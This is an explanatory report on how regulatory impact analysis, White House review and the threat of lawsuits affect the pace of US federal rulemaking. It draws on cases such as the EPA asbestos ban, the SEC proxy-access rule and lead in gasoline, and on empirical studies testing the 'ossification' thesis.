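The Trump administration has cut the time for reviewing repeals. Clark's memorandum of 21 October 2025 set a limit of 28 days for deregulatory actions and 14 days for repeals of "facially unlawful" rules, according to *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, by former OIRA analyst Stuart Shapiro in The Regulatory Review. RegWriter's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* (2025) notes exceptions for complex rules. The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) reports Clark's complaint that the "ossification of the regulatory process" was holding up the administration's agenda. Supporters of regulation have for decades used the word "ossification" to explain why agencies issue so few rules.

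The memorandum also reduces the analysis agencies must do. They need not put numbers on some benefits of deregulation, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom". OIRA will also presume that deregulatory actions are exempt from certain duties under other executive orders, including consultation with Native American tribes, according to *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

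Some repeals arguably merit quick review. The agency already has an RIA from when it made the rule, and it may have learned what the rule really costs. If a rule is plainly illegal, its benefits cannot justify keeping it. But repealing a good rule does as much harm as failing to make one. If a rule costs $200 million a year and brings benefits of $300 million, repealing it leaves the country $100 million a year worse off, and a reviewer who looks only at the savings will miss that.

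Shapiro argues that the new limits leave OIRA practically no time to examine a repeal. He also predicts that a future President who favors regulation will now see little reason to demand detailed analysis of strict new rules. The memorandum shows how easily a White House can speed up review for the actions it wants. New rules still face the 90-day limit and the ten-for-one order, so a firm may get a long review of a new rule it opposes and a short review of a repeal it wants. But the memorandum does not have the force of law, and Beveridge & Diamond expects the faster repeals to lead to more lawsuits.

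### The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board has a narrower job than OIRA. It judges the quality of a draft impact assessment and does not negotiate the text of the proposal. After a negative opinion, the department in charge must revise and resubmit the assessment, which can take weeks or months. If the second opinion is also negative, the proposal needs approval at the Commission's political level to go ahead.

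The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave two negative opinions, in May and November 2021, on a proposed directive to make large companies check their supply chains for human rights abuses and environmental damage. The Commission published the proposal in February 2022, about nine months after the first opinion. The board did not cause all of that delay, since the Commission also had to agree on what the directive should require. The Commission publishes the board's opinions, so companies that oppose a proposal can quote official criticism of its analysis when they lobby the European Parliament and national governments.

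## How the prospect of a lawsuit lengthens the analysis

A firm that fails to stop a rule at OIRA or in the comment period can still ask a court to strike it down. Agencies know this from the start and write the RIA partly for judges, so much of the delay that lawsuits cause happens before anyone sues.

### What a court looks for

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court must set aside a rule that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Judges applying this test ask whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence, dealt with serious objections and gave reasons that connect the evidence to its decision, not whether they would have written the same rule. The Supreme Court set out the modern version of the test in 1983, in a case that the insurer State Farm brought over the repeal of a car safety rule, so the test also covers repeals.

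Executive Order 12866 gives nobody a right to sue over an RIA, but a court may still examine one. Some statutes tell an agency to consider costs, and the RIA is then the evidence that it did. An agency may also give the RIA as a reason for its decision. Sometimes judges examine an RIA merely because it is in the agency's file. *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, 2024) gives the example of a fuel economy rule for light trucks. The statute did not require a cost-benefit analysis, but an appeals court still faulted the agency for putting no money value on carbon emissions.

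Courts usually defer to an agency on difficult scientific questions. They are more willing to strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important cost, benefit or alternative, hid its method, or made a choice that its own analysis contradicted. In Bull and Ellig's review of appeals court cases, cited by Carrigan and colleagues, the agency's analysis survived 57% of the time. Where it failed, the court found slightly more often that the agency had regulated too little than too much. Campaign groups, as well as firms, can therefore use a weak RIA against an agency.

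### Why agencies write so much

The Administrative Procedure Act requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. In 1968, an appeals court warned agencies not to take those words literally. Courts later developed "hard look" review, which requires an agency to show its reasoning on every important point. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce (2012) blames this review for explanations that run to hundreds of pages.

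Courts have also struck down final rules because the proposal did not foreshadow them or did not identify a study that the agency later relied on. An agency that finds a better study after the comment period may have to take comments again. An agency is therefore safest if it has almost finished the rule and its evidence before it publishes the proposal. Pierce cites a study of 90 EPA rules in which the work took four years on average before the proposal and a year and a half after it.

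When a court strikes down a rule because of a gap in the analysis, other agencies check their own drafts for the same gap. They cannot tell which gap the next court will notice, so they try to fill all of them. An agency could lose the whole rule over an omission that would have taken a few weeks to fix. Each addition is reasonable, but together they can delay a rule by years. In the sample that Carrigan and colleagues studied, the explanation published with a proposed rule averaged about 60,000 words, and the longest ran to 306,000.

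Pierce says he is not neutral, because he accepted long ago that the procedures have "ossified" rulemaking, a claim other scholars dispute. He limits the claim to controversial, high-stakes rules, and counts about a hundred of these a year. Agencies can still issue routine rules quickly.

### The asbestos ban

In 1979 the EPA announced that it might act against asbestos under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a 1976 law that lets the agency restrict or ban chemicals. A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies. The EPA proposed a rule in 1986, and in 1989 it issued a ban on almost all asbestos products, to take effect in three stages ending in 1996. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

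Manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down most of the ban. The Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) applied a stricter test than usual. TSCA required "substantial evidence" for a rule, and it told the EPA to choose the least burdensome requirement that would give adequate protection. The court found several faults in the analysis:

- The EPA had compared a total ban with no new rule. It had considered five versions of the ban, but they differed only in their dates, and it had not estimated what warning labels or tighter workplace controls would achieve.
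- It had counted the lives saved over only 13 years and called the rest "unquantified benefits", although a 20-year-old worker would remain at risk for decades after that.
- It had discounted benefits from the year in which people breathed in asbestos, when it should have used the year in which they would fall ill.
- It had not assessed the dangers of substitutes. Makers of plastic pipe use a chemical that causes cancer, and a study that the EPA itself had commissioned left open whether replacement brakes without asbestos would be safe in older cars.
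- After the hearings closed, it had added a new method of estimating exposure, which raised the number of deaths avoided from 120 to 168. Nobody outside the agency had a chance to comment on it.

The ban looked affordable on average, but the EPA's own figures showed that parts of it were very expensive:

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
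| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

Some of these criticisms were sound. A 13-year limit makes little sense for a disease that takes decades to develop, and a longer period would probably have helped the EPA's case. But to correct everything, the EPA would have had to analyze several alternatives for each product, study the substitutes and take another round of comments. The court said that the EPA did not have to seek out and test every substitute, but that it did have to weigh any credible evidence submitted to it that a substitute was dangerous. Each credible study from a manufacturer could therefore add to the EPA's work.

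The EPA did not redo the ban. According to the EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*, a few products, including flooring felt and some specialty papers, stayed off the market, as did any new use of asbestos. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered TSCA a dead letter because the EPA stopped trying to ban chemicals under it after the ruling. Yet the court had praised the EPA's work on brakes, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the agency expected to prevent. The court suggested it might have upheld the ban on brakes for new cars if the EPA had properly considered the alternatives. The EPA might therefore have saved an important part of the rule with more work.

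Congress amended TSCA in 2016. An asbestos victims' group later argued in a court brief that the amendments had removed the barriers behind the 1991 ruling, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Seeks Changes in Asbestos Rule Affecting Chlorine Makers*. In March 2024, 45 years after its first announcement and 33 years after the ruling, the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the one type of asbestos that American industry still used. Congress was also responsible for some of that delay, because it wrote the original test and took 25 years after the ruling to change it.

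The chemical industry sued over the 2024 asbestos rule because it considered the rule too strict, while unions and health groups sued to have it strengthened. In June 2025 the EPA asked the court to pause the case while the agency reconsidered parts of the rule (Bursick and Hansen, 2025, *EPA to Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge*). The agency dropped that plan three weeks later. The changes could have taken two and a half years, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025).

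The Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the rule on 19 November 2026. It held in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) that none of the challengers had standing, because none had proved the kind of concrete injury that entitles someone to sue. The rule therefore remains in force. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive a challenge in an appeals court. But the judges did not examine the EPA's analysis, so the ruling does not show that the EPA can now write one that would satisfy them.

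### The proxy-access rule

In August 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule on elections to company boards. Shareholders who wanted to nominate their own candidate normally had to print and send out their own election materials. The new rule let shareholders who had held at least 3% of the voting power for three years put a candidate in the company's materials, known as proxy materials. Two business groups, the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce, sued the next month.

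The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in July 2011. It found that the SEC had not adequately met its statutory duty to consider the rule's effect on efficiency, competition and capital formation (*Bus. Roundtable v. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n*, 2011). It was the SEC's third such defeat since 2005.

The SEC had recognized that companies might spend heavily to defeat shareholders' candidates, but it had not estimated how much, although data were available. The Chamber of Commerce had reported that recent contests cost large companies $4 million to $14 million each, and smaller ones $800,000 to $3 million. The SEC had suggested that some boards might choose not to fight, but the court found no evidence for that. In describing the benefits, the SEC had also assumed that shareholders would use the rule often, but in describing the costs it had assumed they would use it rarely.

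The court also objected to how the SEC had weighed the research. The SEC had discounted several studies suggesting that shareholders' candidates harm company performance, and had relied on two others that the court thought unpersuasive. The court also found that the SEC had not properly answered the concern that unions and public pension funds would use the rule to win concessions for workers.

Some of these faults would have been easy to fix. The SEC could have used the Chamber's figures to give a range of costs, and used the same forecast for costs and benefits. Uncertainty about company performance would have been harder to resolve. The SEC itself called the evidence "mixed", and more months of work would not necessarily have settled the matter. If a court demands firm evidence where researchers disagree, an agency can spend a long time on the question and still lose the case.

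The SEC did not appeal. In March 2012 its lawyers and economists issued guidance instructing staff to involve economists from the start of a rule and to include all the standard parts of an RIA. The agency also hired more economists. *The Long Road Back* (2012), a law review article, agrees that the proxy-access rule was badly flawed but doubts that poor cost-benefit analysis was the reason. It argues that the new procedures, which focus on economic analysis, probably do not address the real weaknesses in how the SEC makes rules. If that is right, the SEC responded to the lawsuit by doing more of the analysis the judges had asked for, without necessarily improving its rules.

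### Whether a better RIA protects a rule

Carrigan and colleagues tested whether good analysis helps an agency in court. They studied 126 economically significant rules that OIRA had reviewed as proposals between 2008 and 2013 and that agencies later finalized. Trained evaluators had scored each RIA from 0 to 20 on how well it dealt with the problem, the alternatives, the benefits and the costs, and the average score was 10.7. Courts struck down at least part of 23 of the rules, or 18%.

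Across all 126 rules, the quality of the RIA made no clear difference to whether the agency lost in court. For the 53 rules where the agency had explained how it used the RIA to make its decision, each extra point on the RIA's score was associated with a 3.7 percentage point lower chance of losing. For the other rules, a better RIA did not help. Explaining the use of a very poor RIA, one that scored five or less, seemed to make a loss more likely, perhaps because it drew the judges' attention to the RIA.

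Better analysis may therefore save time overall. Suppose that losing in court costs an agency five years. If the better RIA really causes the lower risk, one more point saves an average of

0.037 × 60 months ≈ 2.2 months

An agency comes out ahead if it can gain the point with one month of work, but not if it needs six. The time from sending the proposal to OIRA to publishing the final rule had no clear link with losing in court. Agencies lost less often when their explanations were long, which suggests they have reason to write them. They also lost less often when Congress had set a deadline for the rule, so the deadlines do not seem to have hurt them. The researchers think this may be because such rules are priorities and have a clear legal basis.

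The evidence is only suggestive. With just 23 losses and more than 20 other factors in the model, a few cases decided differently could have changed the result. Agencies that write good RIAs may also have better lawyers. And the study counts every loss, including those where the judges never looked at the RIA.

Good analysis also seems to do little to prevent lawsuits. Most officials Ellig interviewed for an earlier study said that whether someone sues depends on how costly and controversial a rule is. An agency with a costly rule should therefore expect to defend its RIA, even if the analysis is good.

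### How a stay causes delay

A stay frees firms from complying with a rule until judges lift the stay, which may be years later. To decide whether to grant one, judges consider how likely the challenger is to win, whether it would suffer harm that a later victory could not repair, and how a stay would affect other people and the public. They decide before they have studied the case in full, so they can suspend a rule that they or a higher court will later uphold.

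This happened to the EPA's Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, which limited power plant pollution that drifts into other states. The first limits were due to apply on 1 January 2012. Two days earlier, the D.C. Circuit granted a stay to the power companies and states that had sued. It struck down the rule in August 2012, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in April 2014, and the limits took effect in January 2015. The challengers later got the EPA to reconsider the limits for some states, but the rule stayed in force. They lost on the main question but delayed the limits by three years, during which an older, weaker rule applied to the plants.

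An agency can also suspend its own rule during a lawsuit. The SEC did this with the proxy-access rule, which never took effect.

The possibility of a stay gives agencies another reason to write long explanations. In June 2024 the Supreme Court suspended a later EPA plan on pollution that crosses state lines because it thought the agency had probably failed to answer one concern raised in the comments. The Court had not yet ruled on the plan as a whole.

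### The Supreme Court decisions of 2024

Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under the doctrine of *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Courts should still defer to agencies on facts and policy choices, because the decision did not change the arbitrary-and-capricious test. But a court that rejects the agency's reading of the statute can make the RIA useless, because the agency has analyzed a rule it had no power to issue. Some agencies may therefore also analyze a fallback version of a rule, in case the court prefers a narrower reading.

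In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*, the Supreme Court held that the general six-year limit for challenging a federal rule starts when the rule first injures the challenger, not when the agency issues it. Corner Post, a truck stop that opened in 2018, could therefore challenge a 2011 rule on the fees that banks charge shops for debit-card payments. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down that rule but put his decision on hold for an appeal. An agency may now have to defend an analysis many years after the people who wrote it have left. Some statutes set shorter limits, such as the 60 days that TSCA gives challengers.

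In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down another EPA rule under TSCA, a ban on most uses of the solvent methylene chloride. According to the National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval*, the EPA had judged the risk of the chemical as a whole, but the court held that the Act requires a judgment on each use. Chemical Processing's *EPA's Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned* reports that the judges also concluded that the EPA's analysis ignored studies that found no significant harm and failed to account for workers' protective equipment.

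After *Loper Bright*, courts will probably reject more of agencies' readings of their statutes, as this one did. But the same court struck down the asbestos ban in 1991, when *Chevron* was still the law, so the EPA might have lost this case anyway. The government has also used *Loper Bright* to remove rules without waiting for a lawsuit. In April 2025 President Trump named it as one of ten decisions that agencies should use to identify unlawful rules for quick repeal. The decision may therefore speed up the repeal of old rules and make new ones harder to defend.

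## How much delay the required procedures cause

Analysis, White House review and preparing for possible lawsuits all take time, but adding up the months does not show how much sooner agencies would issue rules without them. Law professors have mostly assumed that the total delay is long. Researchers who tried to measure it have mostly found less delay, but they looked mainly at the period after an agency publishes a proposed rule.

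### McGarity's claim

Donald Elliott, who served as the EPA's general counsel, described slow rulemaking as "ossification" at a conference at Duke University in 1990. The word means the hardening of tissue into bone, and he later guessed that he had picked a medical metaphor because his wife at the time was in medical school. The law professor Thomas McGarity turned the idea into a thesis in 1992, in an article that Yackee and Yackee, in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, treat as its classic statement. He argued that new analytical requirements and stricter courts had made rulemaking "increasingly rigid and burdensome" over the previous fifteen years, with four bad results:

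- Agencies fail to issue rules that they should issue.
- The rules that they do issue take longer.
- They abandon more of their proposals.
- They turn to guidance and other informal substitutes.

McGarity blamed the delay mostly on the courts, and less on the White House and Congress. When the Federal Trade Commission began to write industry-wide rules in 1962, it generally took one to two years to turn a proposal into a final rule. Thirty years later, he thought an average rule might take five years.

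### Forty years of rules at the Interior Department

To test the thesis, Yackee and Yackee compared rulemaking before and after the required procedures increased. They collected the rules that the Department of the Interior proposed for public comment from 1950 to 1990, and matched 2,718 final rules to their proposals. The department manages federal land, parks and wildlife, and its main agencies existed throughout the period, whereas the EPA and OSHA date only from 1970. They split the period at the end of 1975 because McGarity had dated the problem from the late 1970s.

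The department's rule-making slowed after 1975. Before 1976, it finished about 80% of its successful proposals within 200 days and about 90% within a year. Afterwards, it finished only about 40% within 200 days and 65% within a year, and it took roughly two years to reach 90%. But very long delays stayed rare, with only 17 rules in the whole period taking five years or more.

McGarity's other predictions were less accurate. The department proposed about 72 rules a year from 1955 to 1975 and about 111 a year from 1976 to 1990. It completed nearly 89% of its proposals in the earlier period and nearly 88% in the later one, and there was no clear sign that it had switched to informal substitutes.

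About four-fifths of the growth in proposals came from one agency, the Fish and Wildlife Service. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 had given it the job of deciding which species to protect. The new procedures therefore did not stop the department from taking on a large new duty, but they may still have made rules harder to write.

Whether the extra time counts as ossification depends on the standard. Yackee and Yackee used McGarity's own examples to set theirs, and proposed calling rulemaking ossified if most rules took more than two years. That standard is lenient, because a department could go from six months per rule to 23 without being considered ossified. They also point out that the public benefited from the longer process. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, and much of the new text explained the rule and answered comments.

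McGarity told them over dinner that they had not tested his claim, which was that rulemaking is worse than it should be. That may be true even if rulemaking has not become worse. They replied with opinion polls showing that the public had become more conservative by the 1980s and was not calling for much more regulation. But polls about government in general are weak evidence of how many rules a department needs, and Congress had passed several new laws that only rules could put into effect.

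### Studies of other agencies

An earlier study by the same authors (2010) covered the whole federal government. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, calls it the most sophisticated test up to that time in *In Search of Slowness*, published in The Regulatory Review. *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (O’Connell 2007) used the Unified Agenda to count the rules agencies began, finished and withdrew. Johnson, in *Ossification's demise?*, looked only at the EPA. A study in *Regulation*, a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, covered only the costliest rules.

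| Study | Rules | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee, Interior | 2,718 final rules, 1950–1990 | Proposal to final rule | About 65% within a year after 1975, 90% before |
| Their 2010 study, all agencies | 14,495 rules, up to 2006 | Proposal to final rule | Most well within two years |
| O’Connell | Unified Agenda reports, 1983–2003 | Numbers of rules; duration at ten agencies | Nine of the ten averaged under two years |
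| Johnson | EPA rules finished 2001–2005 | Proposal to final rule | Average of 1.5 to 2 years |
| Cato Institute | 361 economically significant rules, 2005–2014 | First Unified Agenda entry to final rule | Median of 401 days |

O'Connell concluded that rulemaking is probably not significantly ossified. But she also found that agencies increasingly issue binding rules without taking comments first, which suggests they find the normal procedure burdensome. In *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, a conference paper on all federal agencies since 1983, Yackee and Yackee (2012) also found no sign that procedures systematically hamper the agencies.

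After allowing for deadlines, budgets and other differences, the 2010 study found that rules subject to White House review went from proposal to final rule faster than other rules. The same was true of the three other procedures it tested. According to The Regulatory Review, White House review was associated with extra delay only for a minority of rules that had already taken much longer than usual. At the EPA, Johnson found that reviewed rules took about as long as others, and that economically significant ones took less time than the other rules on the agency's agenda.

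An extra review is unlikely to save time by itself. The 2010 study suggests that officials pay more attention to rules that they must send to the White House. Officials may also do more of the work on those rules before proposing them, which leaves less for later. If so, a procedure could lengthen rule-making overall while shortening the part that the study measured.

### Pierce's reply

Pierce answered the Interior study in the law review issue that published it. He praised the data but gave four reasons for thinking they had no bearing on ossification.

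He objected that the study leaves out the time before the proposal. The objection is sound, and Yackee and Yackee accept it. In the study of 90 EPA rules that he cites, the stage before the proposal took more than twice as long as the stage after it. The EPA also kept changing many of those rules for years after issuing them, in response to petitions and lawsuits. The 90 rules set limits on toxic air pollution, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio for Interior's rules on fishing seasons or park signs. If the ratio did hold at Interior, a rule that took two years after the proposal would have taken more than seven in all.

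He also objected that most of the department's rules are minor, so an average over thousands of them will hide any delay to the costly, controversial ones. Yackee and Yackee agree that they did not sort the Interior rules by importance, because they could not judge importance reliably from the text. In their 2010 study, they did check economically significant rules and found no extra delay. This is evidence against Pierce, but it too covers only the time after a rule is proposed.

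Pierce also objects to using 1975 as the dividing line. Lower courts had already slowed rulemaking by then, and the Supreme Court removed some of the burden in 1973 and 1978 by stopping lower courts from requiring oral hearings. He would rather compare rulemaking before and after 1906, when Congress first combined mandatory procedures with court review. His example is a federal steamboat safety board, created by Congress in 1852, that worked without court review and cut boiler explosions by 80% in five years. The modern car safety agency, by contrast, spent almost twenty years on a single well-known hazard. These cases are too different to show how much of the gap is due to procedure. The Interior data could partly answer his objection to the date, because they start in 1950 and researchers could move the dividing line to 1965.

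Finally, Pierce suggested judging delay by the deadlines that Congress sets. One study found that the EPA had met only 17% of 328 deadlines for rules under the Clean Air Act. That may be as much because the deadlines were too short as because the EPA was slow. For example, Congress gave the Interior Department far too little time to write its complicated rules on surface mining.

The Interior data include proposals that the department later abandoned, and the share it abandoned barely changed. But Yackee and Yackee concede that the data cannot show which rules the procedures deterred the department from proposing. Johnson thinks effects like this probably matter more than any change in how quickly an agency finishes its proposals. Officials might hesitate to propose rules because opponents often challenge them. In Johnson's figures, opponents challenged 75% of the EPA's economically significant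 rules.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

Officials do more analysis for difficult, contested rules because they expect opposition, and that opposition also slows the rules down. Simply comparing rules that had more analysis with rules that had less can therefore greatly overstate the delay that analysis causes.

Suppose an agency issues 80 easy rules and 20 hard ones. Without a full RIA, an easy rule takes 12 months and a hard one 48. A full RIA adds three months to either, and the agency writes one for 8 of the easy rules and 18 of the hard ones. The average times are then

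with a full RIA: (8 × 15 + 18 × 51) / 26 ≈ 40 months

without: (72 × 12 + 2 × 48) / 74 ≈ 13 months

The gap is 27 months, but the RIA added only three, so attributing the whole gap to the RIA overstates the delay it causes. Researchers can reduce this error by comparing rules of similar difficulty, but difficulty is hard to measure. The comparison can also understate the delay. Important rules get more staff and more attention from senior officials, so a rule with an RIA may move quickly despite it.

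Case studies do not settle how much delay the procedures cause. The Food and Drug Administration spent more than ten years deciding what share of peanut butter must be peanuts, under trial-like procedures that produced a transcript of nearly 8,000 pages. But Robert Hamilton, who studied the case, attributed much of the delay to officials who thought the rule unimportant and did not make it a priority. In 2010, Interior Department officials told Yackee and Yackee that the department's own legal office was one of their main sources of delay. Some rule writers called it a "black hole" where a draft could vanish for months or years. The lawyers put lawsuits first, so litigation delayed even rules that nobody had challenged.

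Comparing governments with different procedures is more promising. According to The Regulatory Review, Stuart Shapiro, the former OIRA analyst, matched American states that impose different procedural requirements on their agencies and found that party politics affected the pace of rulemaking but the procedures did not. However, states differ in many other ways, and their procedures may be less demanding than the federal ones.

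### How agencies time their own rules

Agencies also control some of the delay. The political scientist Rachel Potter argues in her 2019 book *Bending the Rules* that officials adjust the pace of a rule to the political climate. She says they tend to slow a rule down and wait for a better moment if the President, Congress or the courts seem likely to oppose it, and hurry to finish it while the climate is friendly. An agency that wants to wait can always take longer over its analysis or its answers to comments.

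O'Connell's figures fit this account. Interior proposed 62 rules between November 1992, when President George H. W. Bush lost the election, and his last day in office. It proposed 18 or 19 in the same weeks around each of the other four changes of power she studied. The EPA proposed 33 rules after Republicans won Congress in 1994, and no more than 17 in any of the other periods. Her model implies about 15% fewer proposals at eight large agencies in a President's first year, probably because it takes time to appoint people and for them to learn the job.

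Agencies can also move quickly when the White House wants them to. In roughly the two years after Congress passed the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms in 2010, the Obama administration completed 61 major rules under the two laws, according to the Cato Institute study. Agencies did not follow the usual order of steps for some of these rules. One rule on preventive health care took effect before it appeared in the Unified Agenda.

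An agency that takes six years to finish a rule may have spent some of that time waiting for a friendlier President or Congress, though perhaps not by choice. If it could finish a rule in six months, it could usually do so while its allies were in power. Longer procedures make it more likely that an election will come before the rule is finished, so procedure and politics add to each other's delays.

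### Ordinary rules and the largest ones

The evidence on ordinary rules is fairly good. Once an agency publishes a proposal, it usually finishes the rule within two years, and often within one. The Interior Department took longer to finish rules after 1975 than before, but it kept issuing them in large numbers. Few ordinary rules need a full RIA, so we can learn little from them about the effect of an RIA. Johnson found that fewer than 1% of the EPA's rules were economically significant.

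The median of 401 days in the Cato Institute study is the best single figure for the largest rules. It seems to refute Pierce, because it covers the kind of rule he had in mind and includes some of the time before the proposal. But the times varied widely. About 46% of the 361 rules took less than a year, while 40 (11%) took more than five years, and six of those took more than ten.

The quick rules and the slow ones came from different agencies. The office that runs Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, took a median of just over a year. Many of its rules set payment rates for the coming year. These count as economically significant because of the sums involved, but the office writes them every year to a fixed timetable. The EPA's air office typically took two and a half years. OSHA finished only four rules in the period, and they took a decade on average. A rule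 that imposes new technical duties on an industry is more like the EPA's and OSHA's rules than Medicare's, so it will probably take longer than 401 days.

The starting date also makes the figure too low. Work on a rule can begin before its first entry in the Unified Agenda, and 22 of the rules came out before they had any entry. Excluding those 22 raises the median to 440 days. The study also covers only finished rules and leaves out time spent on any later lawsuit. The authors had reason to welcome a low figure because they argue that agencies face too few obstacles, but they report the slow cases openly.

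None of these studies covers rules issued after 2014, so they provide no evidence about the ten-for-one order, the recent staff cuts or OIRA's review of independent agencies.

### Data that would isolate the effect of the RIA

The total length of an RIA is not the delay it causes. If economists and lawyers work at the same time, the RIA holds up the proposal only when it is the last part to be ready:

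delay from the RIA = time until the RIA is ready − time until everything else is ready (or zero, if that is negative)

An RIA that takes 14 months delays a rule by two months if the legal text and engineering studies, prepared at the same time, take 12, and not at all if they take 15. To measure the delay, researchers would need agencies' internal records of when each part began and ended and how long drafts waited for data or approval. They would also need to know which work the agency would have done without an RIA.

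Yackee and Yackee suggest studying rules that a statute orders an agency to write, and counting the time from the day the statute took effect. Researchers could also compare the rules Congress ordered with those agencies proposed, to find any that were never proposed. But rules ordered by Congress often have deadlines and political support, so they may move faster than rules an agency starts on its own.

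A change in the threshold for a full RIA offers a way to test cause. From April 2023 to January 2025 the threshold was $200 million a year instead of $100 million. A rule with an expected effect of $150 million therefore needed a full RIA before and after that period, but not during it. Researchers could measure how much faster such rules became, and subtract any change in the speed of rules above $200 million, which needed a full RIA throughout:

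effect of the RIA = (time before − time during) for rules of $100–200 million − (time before − time during) for rules above $200 million

The subtraction removes anything that sped up or slowed down both groups equally, such as a coming election. But the period lasted only 21 months, so few rules can have started and finished within it, and agencies may already have written the RIAs for many of the others. Officials can also influence which group a rule falls into, because they estimate the rule's effect themselves.

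## When the analysis is worth the wait

Regulatory analysis can stop an agency from issuing a harmful rule, lead it to a cheaper one, or show that a rule should be stricter. Any of these can be worth a long delay. But the total gain depends on how often analysis changes a rule, which researchers have found hard to establish.

### The case for analysis

Some rules achieve far more for their cost than others. *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2008) reports that a 1993 rule on childproof lighters cost about $100,000 for each life it saved, while a 1991 EPA rule on solid waste cost more than $100 billion per life. The paper also covers 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 for which agencies had put money values on a large part of the costs and benefits. By the government's own figures, 14 of these rules probably had costs greater than their benefits, by a total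 of about $2.8 billion a year.

Analysis can also turn up alternatives that an agency would otherwise miss. Ellig (2016), in *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, gives the example of a 2015 Food and Drug Administration rule on the safety of animal food. The documented harm came mainly from salmonella that people caught from pets and pet food, but the rule also covered livestock feed, where the agency's only evidence that the rule would help was expert opinion. The agency could have regulated pet food alone, or tried to persuade people to wash their hands after feeding their pets. Ellig blames the missed alternatives on the first RIA, which did not estimate the benefits at all.

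A third argument is that the analysis can guard against lobbying. In *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, Dudley (2025), who once ran OIRA, warns that special interests press for rules that suit them, and she sees the requirement to start from a public problem as a safeguard. She adds that an RIA should inform a decision rather than determine it, since officials also have to consider the law, fairness and politics.

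### Lead in gasoline

The best-known success is the EPA's analysis of lead in gasoline. Refiners had added lead since the 1920s as a cheap way to raise octane. When the Reagan administration took office in 1981, it planned to scrap the existing limits on lead. Christopher DeMuth, the OMB official in charge of reviewing them, later said that a "very fine piece of analysis" persuaded everyone that lead did far more harm than they had thought. The administration ended up tightening the limits.

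In the final RIA, Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, worked out how much lead from gasoline ended up in people's blood, how much illness it caused there, and what that illness cost. They also counted damage to cars. Leaded fuel ruins the catalysts that clean exhaust gases, and about 15.5% of the vehicles that needed unleaded gasoline were running on leaded. Hahn and Tetlock give the main estimates, in 1983 dollars:

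| Effect of the stricter limit | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Less illness and death from high blood pressure in adults | over $18 billion |
| Less wear on exhausts and spark plugs, fewer oil changes | about $3 billion |
| Less medical treatment and remedial education for children | almost $2 billion |
| Less of other pollutants from damaged catalysts | about $600 million |
| Extra refining costs | under $2 billion |

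The studies on blood pressure were so new that the EPA decided not to rely on them. The other benefits came to about $5.6 billion, still almost three times the cost. The EPA cut the lead limit from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.50 in July 1985 and to 0.10 in January 1986. The analysis also supported a plan to let refiners who cut lead early save the unused allowance for later, which the economists expected to reduce costs by another $200 million.

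The analysis does not seem to have taken long. The EPA proposed the limits in August 1984 and issued the final rule in March 1985, according to GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986). The EPA later estimated that the analysis had added $6.7 billion to the rule's net benefits, so it would have been worthwhile even if it had delayed the rule by a full year. The economists expected net benefits of $4 billion to $20 billion over four years, so a year's delay would have cost $1 billion to $5 billion.

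The analysis may not deserve all the credit. Schwartz (1994), the RIA's first-named author, writes that the analysis "neutralized the cost issue" and left only the timing to argue about. He contrasts this with the federal housing department's slow progress in removing lead paint. But *Leading the Charge*, a business history of the phase-out, points out that the public opposed weaker limits. Refiners that had already invested in making unleaded gasoline also had little to gain from weaker limits.

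Some critics even use lead as an argument against cost-benefit analysis. Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey, whose work the Cato Institute describes, examined environmental decisions of the 1960s and 1970s and concluded that cost-benefit analysis would have led to worse ones. The 1985 analysis gives them some support. It relied partly on blood samples from 1976 to 1980, when refiners were already using less lead, so the economists could see people's lead levels fall too, which nobody could have done before the first limits. The EPA might have waited a very long time to regulate lead if it had waited for evidence this good.

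### How often analysis changes a rule

Despite successes like lead, Hahn and Tetlock found no evidence that analysis had made a significant difference to regulation in general. One study they cite covered 69 rules agencies proposed between 1967 and 1991. The rules the government rejected cost only slightly more per life saved than the rules it adopted, and final rules were no more cost-effective than proposed ones.

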